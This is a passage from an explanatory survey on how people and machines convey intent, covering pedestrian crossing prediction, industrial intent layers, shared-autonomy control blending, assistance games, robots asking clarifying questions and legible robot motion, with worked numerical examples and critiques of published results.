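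Four seconds ahead, movement is a poor guide to whether a pedestrian will cross. At that point, 38% of the people in the PIE dataset who went on to cross were moving towards the road, compared with 30% of those who did not. Head direction was much more informative, with 73% of crossers having their heads turned to the road, against 37% of non-crossers. GLANCE-LT therefore prompts a vision-language model to check seven cues, including gaze, waiting, traffic lights and other people crossing. It then combines the vision-language model's answer with that of TrEP, an earlier model based on the pedestrian's position and the car's speed.

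The gains are modest. Predicting four seconds ahead on PIE, the combined system has an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.83 for TrEP alone. Its F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed crossings, is 0.66, compared with 0.62 for TrEP. At three seconds, F1 improves more, from 0.68 to 0.73.

Both do much worse in new places. When Vinkestijn and You trained the models on Toronto data and tested them on JAAD, TrEP's AUC at four seconds fell from 0.83 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The combined system fell to 0.56, and the vision-language model on its own did best, at 0.63. JAAD has only 59 usable samples at four seconds, so the exact figures are unreliable, but TrEP also fell from 0.87 to 0.61 at one second. Published scores usually come from models trained and tested on the same dataset, which for PIE means the same city.

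### When the probability is middling

In one of Ashayer and colleagues' examples, a pedestrian has paused near parked cars and the model gives a 0.40 probability of crossing. This should mean that about four in ten such people cross, but often it doesn't. ADAPT's training, for instance, gives extra weight to the rarer outcome. On PIE, where 28% of people cross, even a perfectly trained network of this kind would output 0.5 for a pedestrian with a 28% chance of crossing, unless someone corrected the output afterwards.

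Ashayer and colleagues check calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. On the first version of *PSI*, they report an average gap of 0.36 and a mean squared error of 0.093 for the same probabilities. A gap that large implies a mean squared error of at least 0.13, so the two figures can't both be right under the usual definitions.

Even with perfect calibration, 0.5 would be a poor threshold for braking, because hitting someone is far worse than slowing down needlessly. If it is a thousand times as bad, and slowing would prevent the collision, the car should slow whenever the probability is above 0.001. Braking hard at that threshold would make the car nearly unusable, and dangerous to the traffic behind it. Easing off early is a better response to a middling probability. With a half-second delay and firm braking on a dry road, a car needs about 21 metres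 to stop from 50 km/h but only 9 metres from 30 km/h. Slowing gives the car more time to watch the pedestrian and keeps a full stop possible.

Ashayer and colleagues also let their model abstain when a scene looks unlike its training data. Excluding the riskiest fifth of cases raised accuracy on the second version of *PSI* from 71% to 75%. A car still has to respond to a pedestrian when its model abstains, so in practice it must drive as if the pedestrian might cross.

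A car slowing down also changes what a pedestrian does. Kotseruba and colleagues describe a woman in the JAAD dataset who looks up from her phone near the kerb and slows because a car is still moving. When the car slows, she speeds up and crosses. She probably wanted to reach the other side all along, but became ready to cross in front of this car once it slowed.

A single probability hides this dependence. Suppose that a woman would cross 90% of the time if the car slowed and 10% of the time if it kept its speed. If drivers in the recordings slowed in three eighths of such cases, a predictor would learn the average, 0.40, which is wrong for both choices. The car needs the two separate numbers to plan. Even then, the 10% is no reason to keep going, since she waits mainly because the car has left her no safe alternative. (A car that always slows has the opposite problem, because people may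 learn to exploit it.)

Recordings do not directly supply those two numbers, because a human driver's speed depends partly on whether the driver expects someone to cross. This may be why speed is such a strong cue in GLANCE-LT's tests. At four seconds, a vision-language model given only the speed cue had an F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.55 with all seven cues. In a driverless car, the cue could become circular, because keeping its speed would lower the car's estimate of how likely she is to cross, which would then seem to justify keeping its speed.

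Estimates of whether someone wants to cross should be less prone to this problem. In Rasouli and Kotseruba's tests, the accuracy of these estimates varied by only a few points with the car's speed, although it was low at every speed. The estimates would also help the car identify people like the 898 in Toronto who wanted to cross but didn't, since these pedestrians are the most likely to step out if the car slows.

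## How people convey their intent to machines

A car has to guess what a woman at the kerb wants because she has told it nothing. A plant operator can state her goal outright, for example to produce as much as possible for one order while keeping energy use below 80% of peak load. Her goal may still not reach the controllers that run the plant, because engineers translate it into temperatures, speeds and start times, and the controllers receive only those settings.

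*Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes three problems with how industrial systems handle intent. Intent is lost when only the settings remain and nobody can tell from the running system what they were for. Intents conflict when two programs pursue incompatible goals, and nobody notices until a target is missed or a machine shuts down. Intent becomes stale when the system keeps pursuing a goal that no longer makes sense, such as finishing an order the customer has cancelled. At present, engineers settle many conflicts in advance and operators catch others by watching the plant, but greater autonomy removes some of those people.

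### From a sentence to a record

The proposed Intention Abstraction Layer is software that sits between the person or program that sets goals and the controllers that carry them out. It stores each intention as a record with four parts: the goal, a general strategy, the requirements that must hold, and the context in which the intention applies.

A language model acts as the parser, turning an ordinary sentence into such a record. The model can use only terms from an ontology, a formal vocabulary that engineers extend to cover the plant. A store keeps current and past records, which people or programs can update or retire. When a new record arrives, a monitor compares it with the active ones to check for incompatible demands on the same resource at the same time. Another module explains any conflict in plain language and may suggest a solution.

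Markaj and colleagues simulated one case. A production scheduler wanted to run a high-temperature batch that would draw about 92% of peak load, and an energy manager wanted to keep the total load below 80%. The two records would look roughly like this:

| Part of the record | Production scheduler | Energy manager |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Complete the batch | Limit the plant's load |
| Strategy | High-temperature run | None stated |
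| Requirements | About 92% of peak load | Total load below 80% of peak |
| Context | 14:00 to 16:00 | 13:00 to 17:00 |

The monitor reported that the batch would exceed the cap by 12 percentage points for two hours. The software suggested waiting until 17:00 or reducing the batch's demand. In the simulation, the original schedule exceeded the cap and the postponed one did not.

The language model (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8) only did the parsing, and conventional code compared the records. The layer only gives advice, so a mistake by the model cannot directly change a setting in the plant, but it could hide a conflict. If the parser recorded 92% as 29%, for example, the monitor would find nothing wrong. Markaj and colleagues therefore plan to have operators confirm each record, even when the monitor detects no conflict.

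This one case shows that the parts work together but is little evidence of how reliable they are. Comparing 92 with 80 is easy, but the promised detection of conflicts that no engineer anticipated is harder. The monitor, as described, also looks for pairs of incompatible intentions. Two batches that each draw 45% of peak load would both pass a comparison with the 80% cap, but together they would draw 90%. Detecting that conflict requires calculating the total load.

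The scheduler's sentence also leaves out why anyone wants the batch. If the customer cancels the order, nothing in the record connects the cancellation to the batch, because no one stated the reason for it.

### What to achieve and how to do it

People who manage computer networks have a stricter idea of what counts as stating an intent. In *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022), also known as RFC 9315, intent consists of goals and outcomes, without instructions for achieving them. Keeping one region's traffic out of another region, unless it is going there, is an intent. Setting up a connection from A to B along a particular path is not, because it prescribes the method. Nor is sending an alert whenever a link gets too busy, which is a rule. (RFC 9315 comes from a research group and is not an official internet standard.)

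By this definition, the scheduler's request for a batch at 14:00 is closer to an instruction than an intent. "Finish the order by 20:00" would have let the system find a later slot itself.

Clemm and colleagues expect the user and the system to work out an intent through dialogue. The user begins with an imprecise request, and the system asks about missing details, explains trade-offs and proposes a more exact version. Once they agree on the intent, the system keeps comparing the network's behaviour with it and automatically corrects any difference. It also reports to the user, who can revise or withdraw the intent.

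The automatic correction is meant to counter "intent drift", in which a network gradually stops doing what the user asked. It doesn't help with stale intent, where the system still does what the user asked but the user no longer wants it. It could make things worse by holding the system to an obsolete goal until someone notices that the goal has changed.

In *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, Rueß (2022) argues that an autonomous system has to detect conflicts between intents even while it is running, because people add and change them during operation. Engineers of traditional software, by contrast, can resolve conflicting requirements before they build anything.

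Leaving the method entirely to the machine is not always what people want. Suppose two routes would both bring a drone to its target, one faster and the other less likely to be seen. The operator may care a great deal which one the software picks. Schneider and Miller (2018), in *Operationalized Intent for Communication in Human-Agent Teams*, gave a name to this "how" side of intent, and Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, developed it in a US Air Force dissertation. (The similar term "operational intent" in drone traffic management refers to declared volumes of airspace and times.)

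Operationalized intent consists of a ranking of quality goals, which describe how the team should perform, and a list of constraints. Software estimates the ranking, so operators do not have to state it each time. Schneider had people operate simulated remotely piloted aircraft, asked them for their rankings as the situation changed, and trained an algorithm to predict those rankings. Schneider judged the algorithm's accuracy acceptable by a rule of thumb, so the result shows only that the approach is feasible. Operationalized intent complements network-style intent, which specifies the outcome, by helping to choose among the ways of reaching it.

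### Sharing the controls

A person steering a robot arm with a joystick conveys intent with every push. In shared autonomy, the robot infers the person's goal from those pushes and helps them reach it. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for people with motor impairments. When a user reaches for a tissue close to a cup, for example, the robot estimates the probability that each object is the target and updates these estimates by Bayes' rule as the user moves the joystick.

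The robot then blends her command with its own:

movement = β × user's command + (1 − β) × robot's command

The weight β is the user's share of control. With the settings in the study,

β = 0.6 − 0.4 × C × N

C measures the robot's confidence. It is 0 when the robot's most likely goal has a probability of 0.6 and rises to 1 when that goal is certain. N measures how near the arm is to the object. It is 0 when the distance between them is 80% of the workspace's diagonal and rises to 1 when the distance falls to 10%.

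Suppose the tissue and the cup start equally likely, and the user's push is nine times as likely if she wants the tissue as if she wants the cup. The tissue's probability rises to 0.9, so C is 0.75. If the arm is 24% of the diagonal away, N is 0.8, and β is 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.36. She pushes straight ahead at 5 cm per second, and the robot's command is 3 cm per second ahead and 4 to the left, towards the tissue. The arm moves at 0.36 × 5 + 0.64 × 3 = 3.7 cm per second ahead and 0.64 × 4 = 2.6 to the left.

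A drawback of the formula is that the robot keeps 40% of the control even when it cannot tell which object the user wants. It also takes over completely if she lets go of the joystick, however unsure it is of her goal. Letting go may mean "carry on", but it may also mean that she is confused or wants the arm to stop.

Pulling back may not stop the arm either. If β is 0.36, the robot is heading straight for the tissue at 5 cm per second, and she pulls straight back at the same speed, the arm still moves forward at 1.4 cm per second. Someone who wants the tissue is about as unlikely to pull back as someone who wants the cup, so pulling back barely changes the robot's estimate of which one she wants. To recognize that she wants neither, the robot would need that option in its list of goals.

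Setting the weight well is the hard part of blending. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) notes that the right value depends on factors including the task, the user's skill and preferences, and the robot's uncertainty. Papers also define the weight differently. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), it is the machine's share, so 0 means pure remote control and 1 means full autonomy. That system blends the user's corrections with the robot's planned movement without guessing the user's goal, then uses the result to retrain the robot.

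Averaging two sensible commands can also produce a bad one. If the user steers left around a vase and the robot steers right, an equal blend goes straight into it. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) acknowledges that a blended action can be worse than following either the user or the robot alone, and lists two alternatives. Control can switch between the user and the robot, or the robot can treat the user's command as one input to an optimisation, for instance one that changes the command only when a collision would otherwise be unavoidable.

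The robot can also choose every movement itself, treating the user's command as evidence of what the user wants. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) calls this policy shaping. This method avoids bad averages of the user's and robot's commands but takes more computing. The paper cites earlier work in which users felt less comfortable with policy shaping even though it performed better in some situations. People seem to care about being in control as well as about the result.

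### Learning what someone wants by helping

Shared autonomy usually assumes a short list of goals, such as a tissue and a cup. People often want something less definite, and Rueß sees very little chance of specifying objectives for such machines completely and correctly. An assistance game models this situation mathematically. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on.

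In each round both observe the state of the world and act, and both receive

R(state, person's action, robot's action; θ)

The parameter θ describes what the person wants. She knows its value, but the robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible values and updates that distribution by watching her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning for a helper robot. If the robot learned that a person wants coffee and adopted her desire, it would want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the objective of satisfying her desires. The harder problem is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes she behaves as she would if the robot were not there. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach the robot how to do it. A good teacher would also show it where the spare coffee is and what to do if someone leaves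 the pot on the hotplate.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a game about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips, and that the robot initially considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

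If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that assumes she is working for herself infers only that θ is above 0.5, so its average estimate is 0.75 and it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's. Solving the whole game shows that she should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

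People who know that a robot is learning from them have a reason to behave differently, and designers should expect this. But the robot then has to distinguish between someone teaching it and someone just working. The best pair of strategies assumes that the person and the robot have coordinated perfectly beforehand, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would have to work without this.

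The number of possible rewards has been another obstacle. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes early work on shared autonomy as part of a group of small assistance games, most of which had about ten or fewer. Its own environment has around 10<sup>400</sup>, which is closer to the variety of things people might want from an assistant.

The interaction also becomes less cooperative when a robot serves several people, because each may gain by misleading it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that watches each person choose among some options and then acts to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. Suppose a robot sets the heating in a room that two people share. Someone who likes it slightly warm could act as if she wanted it very hot, to pull the compromise her way, but she would have to sit in the heat while the robot was watching. The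 paper studies how far having to live with their choices discourages people from misleading the robot.

### When to ask

A robot that is unsure what someone wants can ask. It will make mistakes if it asks too rarely and be more trouble than it is worth if it asks too often. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) proposes a system called KnowNo, which has a rule for deciding when to ask. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

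A language model suggests four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence score. These scores can be badly wrong, so the designers first test the model on 400 situations in which they know the right step. If they want the robot to succeed 90% of the time, they look for a threshold that the right step's score reached in roughly 90% of those situations. (The actual calculation is a little stricter, to allow for luck in the choice of situations.)

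Suppose the threshold is 0.25. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both pass, and the robot asks which one to use. If the plastic bowl scores 0.80 and everything else is below 0.25, the robot proceeds without asking. For tasks with several steps, the designers calibrate the threshold using the lowest score the right step received at any point in the task.

Conformal prediction guarantees the success rate however poor the model's scores are, and a better model means fewer requests for help. The idea has therefore stayed relevant even though language models have improved greatly since 2023. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction, needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

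The guarantee covers only new situations drawn from the same mix as the test situations. It holds on average, so the robot could do well on common requests and badly on rare ones. The robot can fail when the only option that passes the threshold is wrong, because it then acts without asking. The proof also assumes that the robot carries out the chosen step correctly, and, as *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) points out, KnowNo assumes that people always answer correctly.

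That paper looks for questions that are both efficient and easy to answer. An efficient question has high information gain, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce the robot's uncertainty. If a person is equally likely to want any of four cups, two on an upper shelf and two on a lower one, "Is it on the upper shelf?" gains 1 bit, while "Is it this one?" gains only 0.81. But the second question may be much easier for someone who cannot remember which shelf her cup is on.

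A robot that lives with someone can also learn when it no longer needs to ask. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, simulated a household robot that helps the same person or different people over several days. Before acting, it can ask what she is trying to do or which particular task she needs help with. It remembers the answers. The researchers scored each method with

utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

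Robots that could ask questions generally gave better help than those that only guessed, but asking more was not always worthwhile. A method that prompted the language model with a few examples was very accurate at individual tasks but asked the most questions. Two methods that learned when to ask reached strong accuracy with fewer questions. One learned by trial and error, and the other treated asking as a way of deferring to a person.

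The score penalizes questions fairly heavily. A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.60, while one that asks at every second step and is right 80% of the time scores only 0.80/1.5, or 0.53. That may fairly reflect the nuisance to someone who wants a book fetched, but it makes little sense when a mistake could mean putting a metal bowl in the microwave. He and colleagues acknowledge that their formula penalizes every question equally, but the harm a mistake would do matters at least as much. Their users were also simulated, so they never got annoyed or gave careless answers.

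### Showing the user what the robot has understood

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that in an assistance game, the person's best action depends on what the robot currently believes. Suppose she wants a tissue, not a cup. If the robot already believes this, she can stop steering. If it believes she wants the cup, she should correct it now. Standard shared autonomy gives her little help in telling which it believes, because the shortest paths to the tissue and the cup may look the same.

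Liu and colleagues had the robot reveal its belief about the person's goal through its movement. The robot favoured movements that would be much more likely if someone were heading for the inferred object than for any other, even if those movements were slightly indirect. In a simulation, 20 participants steered a dot towards one of two objects that lay in almost the same direction. Each trial paused halfway so that participants could say whether the robot had understood them and which object it had inferred.

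| Weight on clear movement | Said the robot understood | Named the inferred object correctly | Collaboration rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 54% | 4.25 |
| Medium | 96% | 96% | 7.00 |
| High | 99% | 99% | 6.95 |

With ordinary assistance, participants did hardly better than guessing between the two objects. A medium weight mostly solved this problem. Some participants found the robot too assertive at the high weight.

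A second study used a real robot arm, 15 participants and two small boxes 8 cm apart. Clearer movement reduced the average force of people's joystick input by 27%, but the average trial took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). Because trials were longer, total effort per trial fell by less, about 18%. Participants' ratings of how intuitive the robot was rose from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10.

These effects are large, but the task suited the method because both experiments used just two objects that were hard to tell apart by direction. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. Clear movement should help the user spot the mistake sooner, but a confident robot also takes more of the control, which makes the mistake harder to correct.

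### Touch, force and muscle signals

A person carrying a table with a humanoid robot can convey her intent by pushing. Cardona and colleagues regard the forces and torques at the point of contact as the clearest signal of what a partner wants in the short term. Sensors in the robot's wrists or joints almost immediately detect a push, a pull or a change in how the two share the load. A robot without such sensors can estimate the force from the difference between the torque its motors produce and the torque its movement should require.

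The robot can respond to this signal without identifying a goal. In impedance control, it behaves as if a spring and a damper connected it to its intended position, so it gives way when she pushes and gently resists sudden movements. The softer the spring, the more easily she can lead the robot away from its intended course.

A robot that relies on force alone may feel sluggish and make her work harder than necessary, because she has to push before it can help. A force can also come from something other than her intent. If the table catches on a door frame, the robot detects a pull much like the one it would detect if she had stopped. Information about the table's position and what it is touching helps distinguish the two cases.

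Other signals can reveal a person's intent earlier. People tend to look at an object before they reach for it, and electrodes on the skin can detect a muscle's activity before it produces measurable force. Cameras can detect the start of a turn from a person's posture. But eye trackers and electrodes can be intrusive and need calibration for each person, sweat and fatigue distort muscle signals, and a large table may block the robot's view of the person's body.

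Cardona and colleagues therefore recommend combining them, with the early signals serving as a prior. If she glances at the left-hand door, the robot can raise its estimate of the probability that she wants to go left, and prepare to step that way. The direction of her push then confirms or overrides that guess. When the signals disagree or the robot's confidence is low, it can yield to her movements. It should also change its stiffness gradually as its estimate changes, because a sudden change would jolt her.

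## How machines show intent through movement

A person clearing a table with a robot can safely take the right-hand glass if she knows the robot is reaching for the left-hand one. The robot's arm gives her evidence of this as soon as it moves, but the shortest reach may be hard to interpret because it could lead to either glass for much of the way. The robot can make its goal clear sooner by taking a slightly longer path.

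### Predictable and legible motion

Predictable motion is what a person who already knows the machine's goal would expect, while legible motion lets a person who does not know the goal infer it early and correctly. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) drew this distinction in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* and found that the two properties can conflict. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) compared the difference to handwriting, which people scrawl in a diary but write more carefully when someone else has to read it.

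To plan a legible path, a robot needs an observer model, which predicts how a person watching will interpret its movement. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that she expects the robot to move efficiently and infers its goal by Bayes' rule:

P(G | S→Q) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))

The robot started at S and is now at Q, and G is one of its possible goals. C(S→Q) is the cost of the path it has taken so far. V(Q, G) and V(S, G) are the lowest possible costs of reaching G from Q and from S. P(G) is the prior probability of G, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The more the robot's route looks like a detour on the way to a goal, the less probable that goal becomes.

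Suppose cost is path length. The robot starts at (0, 0) and has two equally likely goals, at (−1, 4) and (1, 4). It heads straight for the right-hand one. Halfway there, at (0.5, 2), it is 2.06 from the right-hand goal and 2.50 from the left-hand one. Both goals were equally far from the start, so the right-hand goal is now exp(2.50 − 2.06), or about 1.55, times as probable as the other. Its probability is therefore 0.61.

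If the robot instead bends its path through (1.2, 2), the distances from there are 2.01 and 2.97, and the probability is 0.72. The bent path is only about 5% longer.

The legibility score averages this probability over the whole movement:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, where f(t) = T − t

G* is the robot's actual goal, ξ(t) is its position at time t, and T is how long the movement takes. The weight f(t) falls steadily from T to zero, so clarity early in the movement counts most.

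| Time | Weight | Straight path | Bent path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | T | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One quarter | 0.75T | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Halfway | 0.5T | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Three quarters | 0.25T | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| End | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

If both movements take the same time and reach their halfway points together, the scores are 0.58 for the straight path and 0.63 for the bent one. (The modelled observer is only 88% sure even when the robot has arrived. Measuring the scene in smaller units would increase all the costs and make her more confident, so the choice of units does the same job as the rationality parameter in goal recognition.)

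### What observers inferred

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test whether observers agreed with the model. They made slowed-down videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a person, each reaching for one of two objects close together. Some participants were told the goal, drew the path they expected, and rated how well the video matched it from 1 to 7. Others were not told the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it.

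The predictable paths matched people's expectations better than the legible ones, by an average of 0.8 points. The legible paths scored higher on a measure that rewarded quick, correct guesses (6.75 against 5.73, with 2.5 expected from random guessing). Both effects were small, each explaining about 2% of the variation in the answers (η² = 0.02).

HERB did not fit the pattern, because people found its exaggerated reach at least as predictable as its direct one. The researchers asked five other people how they expected HERB to move and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to avoid knocking over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The observer model was based on the assumption that everyone would expect a direct reach.

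The model also fails when the robot exaggerates too much. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out when the model compares goals. In the worked example, a path through (10, 2) would be almost five times as long as the straight one, yet the model would give the right-hand goal a probability of 0.88 at that point. A real observer might think the robot was broken or heading for neither goal.

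To prevent this, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, put a ceiling on the path's cost, which they call a "trust region". They tested seven paths for the dot, from the most predictable to one with a ceiling of 320, and got 297 usable answers. The ceiling explained about 20% of the variation in scores (η² = 0.2), a much larger effect than in the first experiment. Legibility peaked at a ceiling of 40.

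In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. They were more confident about the goal with a ceiling of 40 than with one of 320, and less inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object. (The 2014 paper gives a p-value of 0.45 for the difference in confidence, but the accompanying test statistic implies about 0.02, so this is probably a misprint.)

People who can guess a robot's goal from a video do not necessarily work better with the robot. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance in a physical task shared by people and a robot, and increased measures such as trust and comfort. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found less benefit for supervisors. Each of the 60 participants watched a robot arm place coloured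 shapes in holes 64 times, and pushed it towards the right hole when they thought it needed correcting. Legible motion did not significantly improve their judgements of whether the robot was about to fail.

The study had only ten people in each condition, so it could have missed a modest effect. Its participants also tended to intervene late. When the motion was legible or predictable, they intervened with an average of 4% to 16% of the path remaining, and by then people could usually have told where the arm was going even from a direct path. Legibility probably helps someone more if they have to act early, such as a person reaching for the other glass.

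### Other observer models and other viewpoints

Researchers have since proposed many other ways to score legibility. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, compared ten of them using the same set of movements. They filmed a robot arm making eight hand-designed reaches towards one of three objects, and showed 640 people the first 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a reach. They used the share of people who guessed the right object at each stage as the true measure of legibility.

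The correlation between the scores and people's guesses was typically around 0.5. Even this may overstate how well the scores capture the shape of a movement, since people guess better when they have seen more of it. Some scores were negatively correlated with the guesses because they penalised long paths, and longer clips were easier to guess. The best score is accurate, but calculating it requires people to make guesses, so it costs about as much as running the experiment.

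In a second test, 102 people watched two simulated reaches, stopped halfway, from one of three camera angles. The angle affected how often they guessed correctly, but only two of the ten scores took it into account. One of the two does this by projecting the robot's path onto the observer's field of view before calculating the probabilities. Dragan and Srinivasa's original score ranked the two reaches in the wrong order, although two reaches are too few to show much about how it performs in general.

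In the worked example, how well an observer sees the robot's bend depends on her viewing angle. If she watched from far off to one side, one goal would be almost directly behind the other, and she would hardly see the bend because it would be towards or away from her. The robot would need to exaggerate in some other direction, such as up or down. With several observers around the table, there may be no single path that is clear to all of them.

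One way to improve observer models is to learn them from people's guesses. *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) trains a neural network to predict which goal an observer would infer from a path. The network closely imitated several existing scores and still worked when the number and positions of the goals changed. But its training data came from those scores, so the experiments do not show that it would predict real people's guesses better than those scores do.

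### Crowded scenes

Exaggerating a movement can make the intended goal less clear when there are more than two goals. Suppose a third object stands at (3, 4) in the worked example, and all three are equally likely. The bend through (1.2, 2) now lowers the probability of the middle goal from 0.41 to 0.38 and makes the new object the most likely goal, at 0.47, because the path moves towards the right-hand goal as it moves away from the left-hand one. Dragan and Srinivasa likewise found that the most legible path to the middle of three goals can be the direct one.

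In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with real Baxter robots and 40 participants. One table had five objects in a row, and the other had 20 scattered objects. After each section of a movement, participants ranked the objects they thought the robot was reaching for. The researchers compared their own planner, in which the target pulls the robot's hand towards it and every other object pushes the hand away, with the version of legible motion that had done best in Wallkotter and colleagues' tests.

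With both planners, people's first guesses were much further from the target on the table with 20 objects than on the table with five (p < 0.0001). The planners did about equally well with five objects, but with 20, the new planner was significantly better both early in the movement (p < 0.0001) and later (p < 0.05). These p-values do not measure the size of the improvement. The objects were also arranged differently on the two tables, so the study cannot separate the effect of arrangement from the effect of number.

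Participants complained that the new planner made sharp turns and that the older one "hovered" before dropping onto the target. Many recommended straighter paths. A robot that cannot make its goal clear through movement in such a scene may do better to move directly and indicate the object another way.

### Choosing when to exaggerate

A person who is already fairly sure of the robot's goal gains little from an exaggerated path. In the original two-goal example, suppose she has just asked for the object on the right, so she is 95% sure before the robot moves that it will head there. Bending the path raises her confidence at the halfway point only from 97% to 98%. The bent path still takes longer and may surprise her. A good planner would therefore adjust how much it exaggerates the path to suit the situation.

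Several recent planners use diffusion models, which generate a path by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, give their planner a setting from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible). In simulated reaches for one of two blocks, raising the setting made the robot's paths steadily more legible by the team's own score. At the highest setting, they were about as legible as those of Legibility Diffuser, an earlier model designed to always maximize legibility.

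The scale comes from ranking the training paths by legibility, so its midpoint, 0, marks the middle of that ranking. The team describes 0 as the most predictable motion, but a path there is not necessarily the shortest or the one people would expect.

A robot must also choose which setting to use. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) bases this choice on the layout of the scene. The system draws an ellipse around the line from the robot to its goal. If another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, the robot takes an expressive path, and otherwise it takes a short one. The table gives average results from 100 simulated runs in which a robot arm reached for one of two blocks. The scores for keeping away from the wrong block and for efficiency are on a scale set by the training data, and higher is better.

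| Method | Ambiguous scene: away from wrong block | Ambiguous scene: efficiency | Clear scene: away from wrong block | Clear scene: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion model | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Adaptive model | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

The adaptive model's movements are somewhat less clear than Legibility Diffuser's in ambiguous scenes, but its paths are much shorter. It also worked on a real robot arm, where it took about five seconds to plan a movement. But it accounts only for where the objects are, so it would still exaggerate its movements for someone who had just told it which block to fetch.

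Neither project tested its paths on human observers. Distance from the wrong block is a reasonable proxy for legibility when there are two blocks, but the path through (10, 2) would score even higher on it than the modest bend. Effects can also be smaller outside simulation. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on shared control, legible motion reduced people's effort by 47% in a simulation but by 27% with a real robot arm.

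### Legible plans

The order of a robot's actions can also reveal its goal. A robot making one of several meals could start with an ingredient that only that meal needs. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström find such plans using standard planning software, which generates up to 200 different plans for the robot's goal. A goal recogniser then estimates how probable each goal looks from the opening steps of each plan, by comparing plan costs much as Ramírez and Geffner's method does. Persiani and Hellström's method scores each plan by how clear it makes the true goal on average, subtracts a penalty for length, and chooses the plan with the highest score.

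Persiani and Hellström tested the method on nine kinds of planning problem, with ten examples of each and four possible goals per example. Without a length penalty, the chosen plans had 1.54 times the legibility score of the lowest-cost plans, but 2.09 times the cost. A small penalty reduced these figures to 1.16 and 1.36, and a larger one almost eliminated both the gain and the extra cost.

The averages combine very different results. When the observer could see every action and there was no penalty, plans in a simulated campus became 1.32 times as legible for only 10% more cost. Block-stacking plans became 2.44 times as legible but more than six times as long, partly because the robot could raise its score by repeating loops of actions. A person watching might well think the robot had malfunctioned. As with the diffusion models, no human observers took part.

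The method also allows for an observer who knows less than the robot. In one example, a rescue robot explores a building while a commander follows its position on a map that shows no obstacles. A detour around rubble could look to her like a trip to another room, so the robot plans its route according to what she believes about the building, even though this takes it over some of the obstacles and makes the trip less efficient.

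Such a robot could also tell the commander about the rubble. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) distinguish between conforming to a person's expectations and changing them through explanation. Explaining once may be more efficient than taking a worse route every time, if the commander has time to listen.

### Early braking

Bystanders usually care less about a machine's destination than about what it will do where their paths cross. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares two kinds of robot motion in a hallway, one that makes the robot's destination clear and one that makes clear on which side it will pass a person. The hypothesis was that the second would be easier to interpret. Similarly, a pedestrian at a crosswalk needs to know whether an approaching car will stop.

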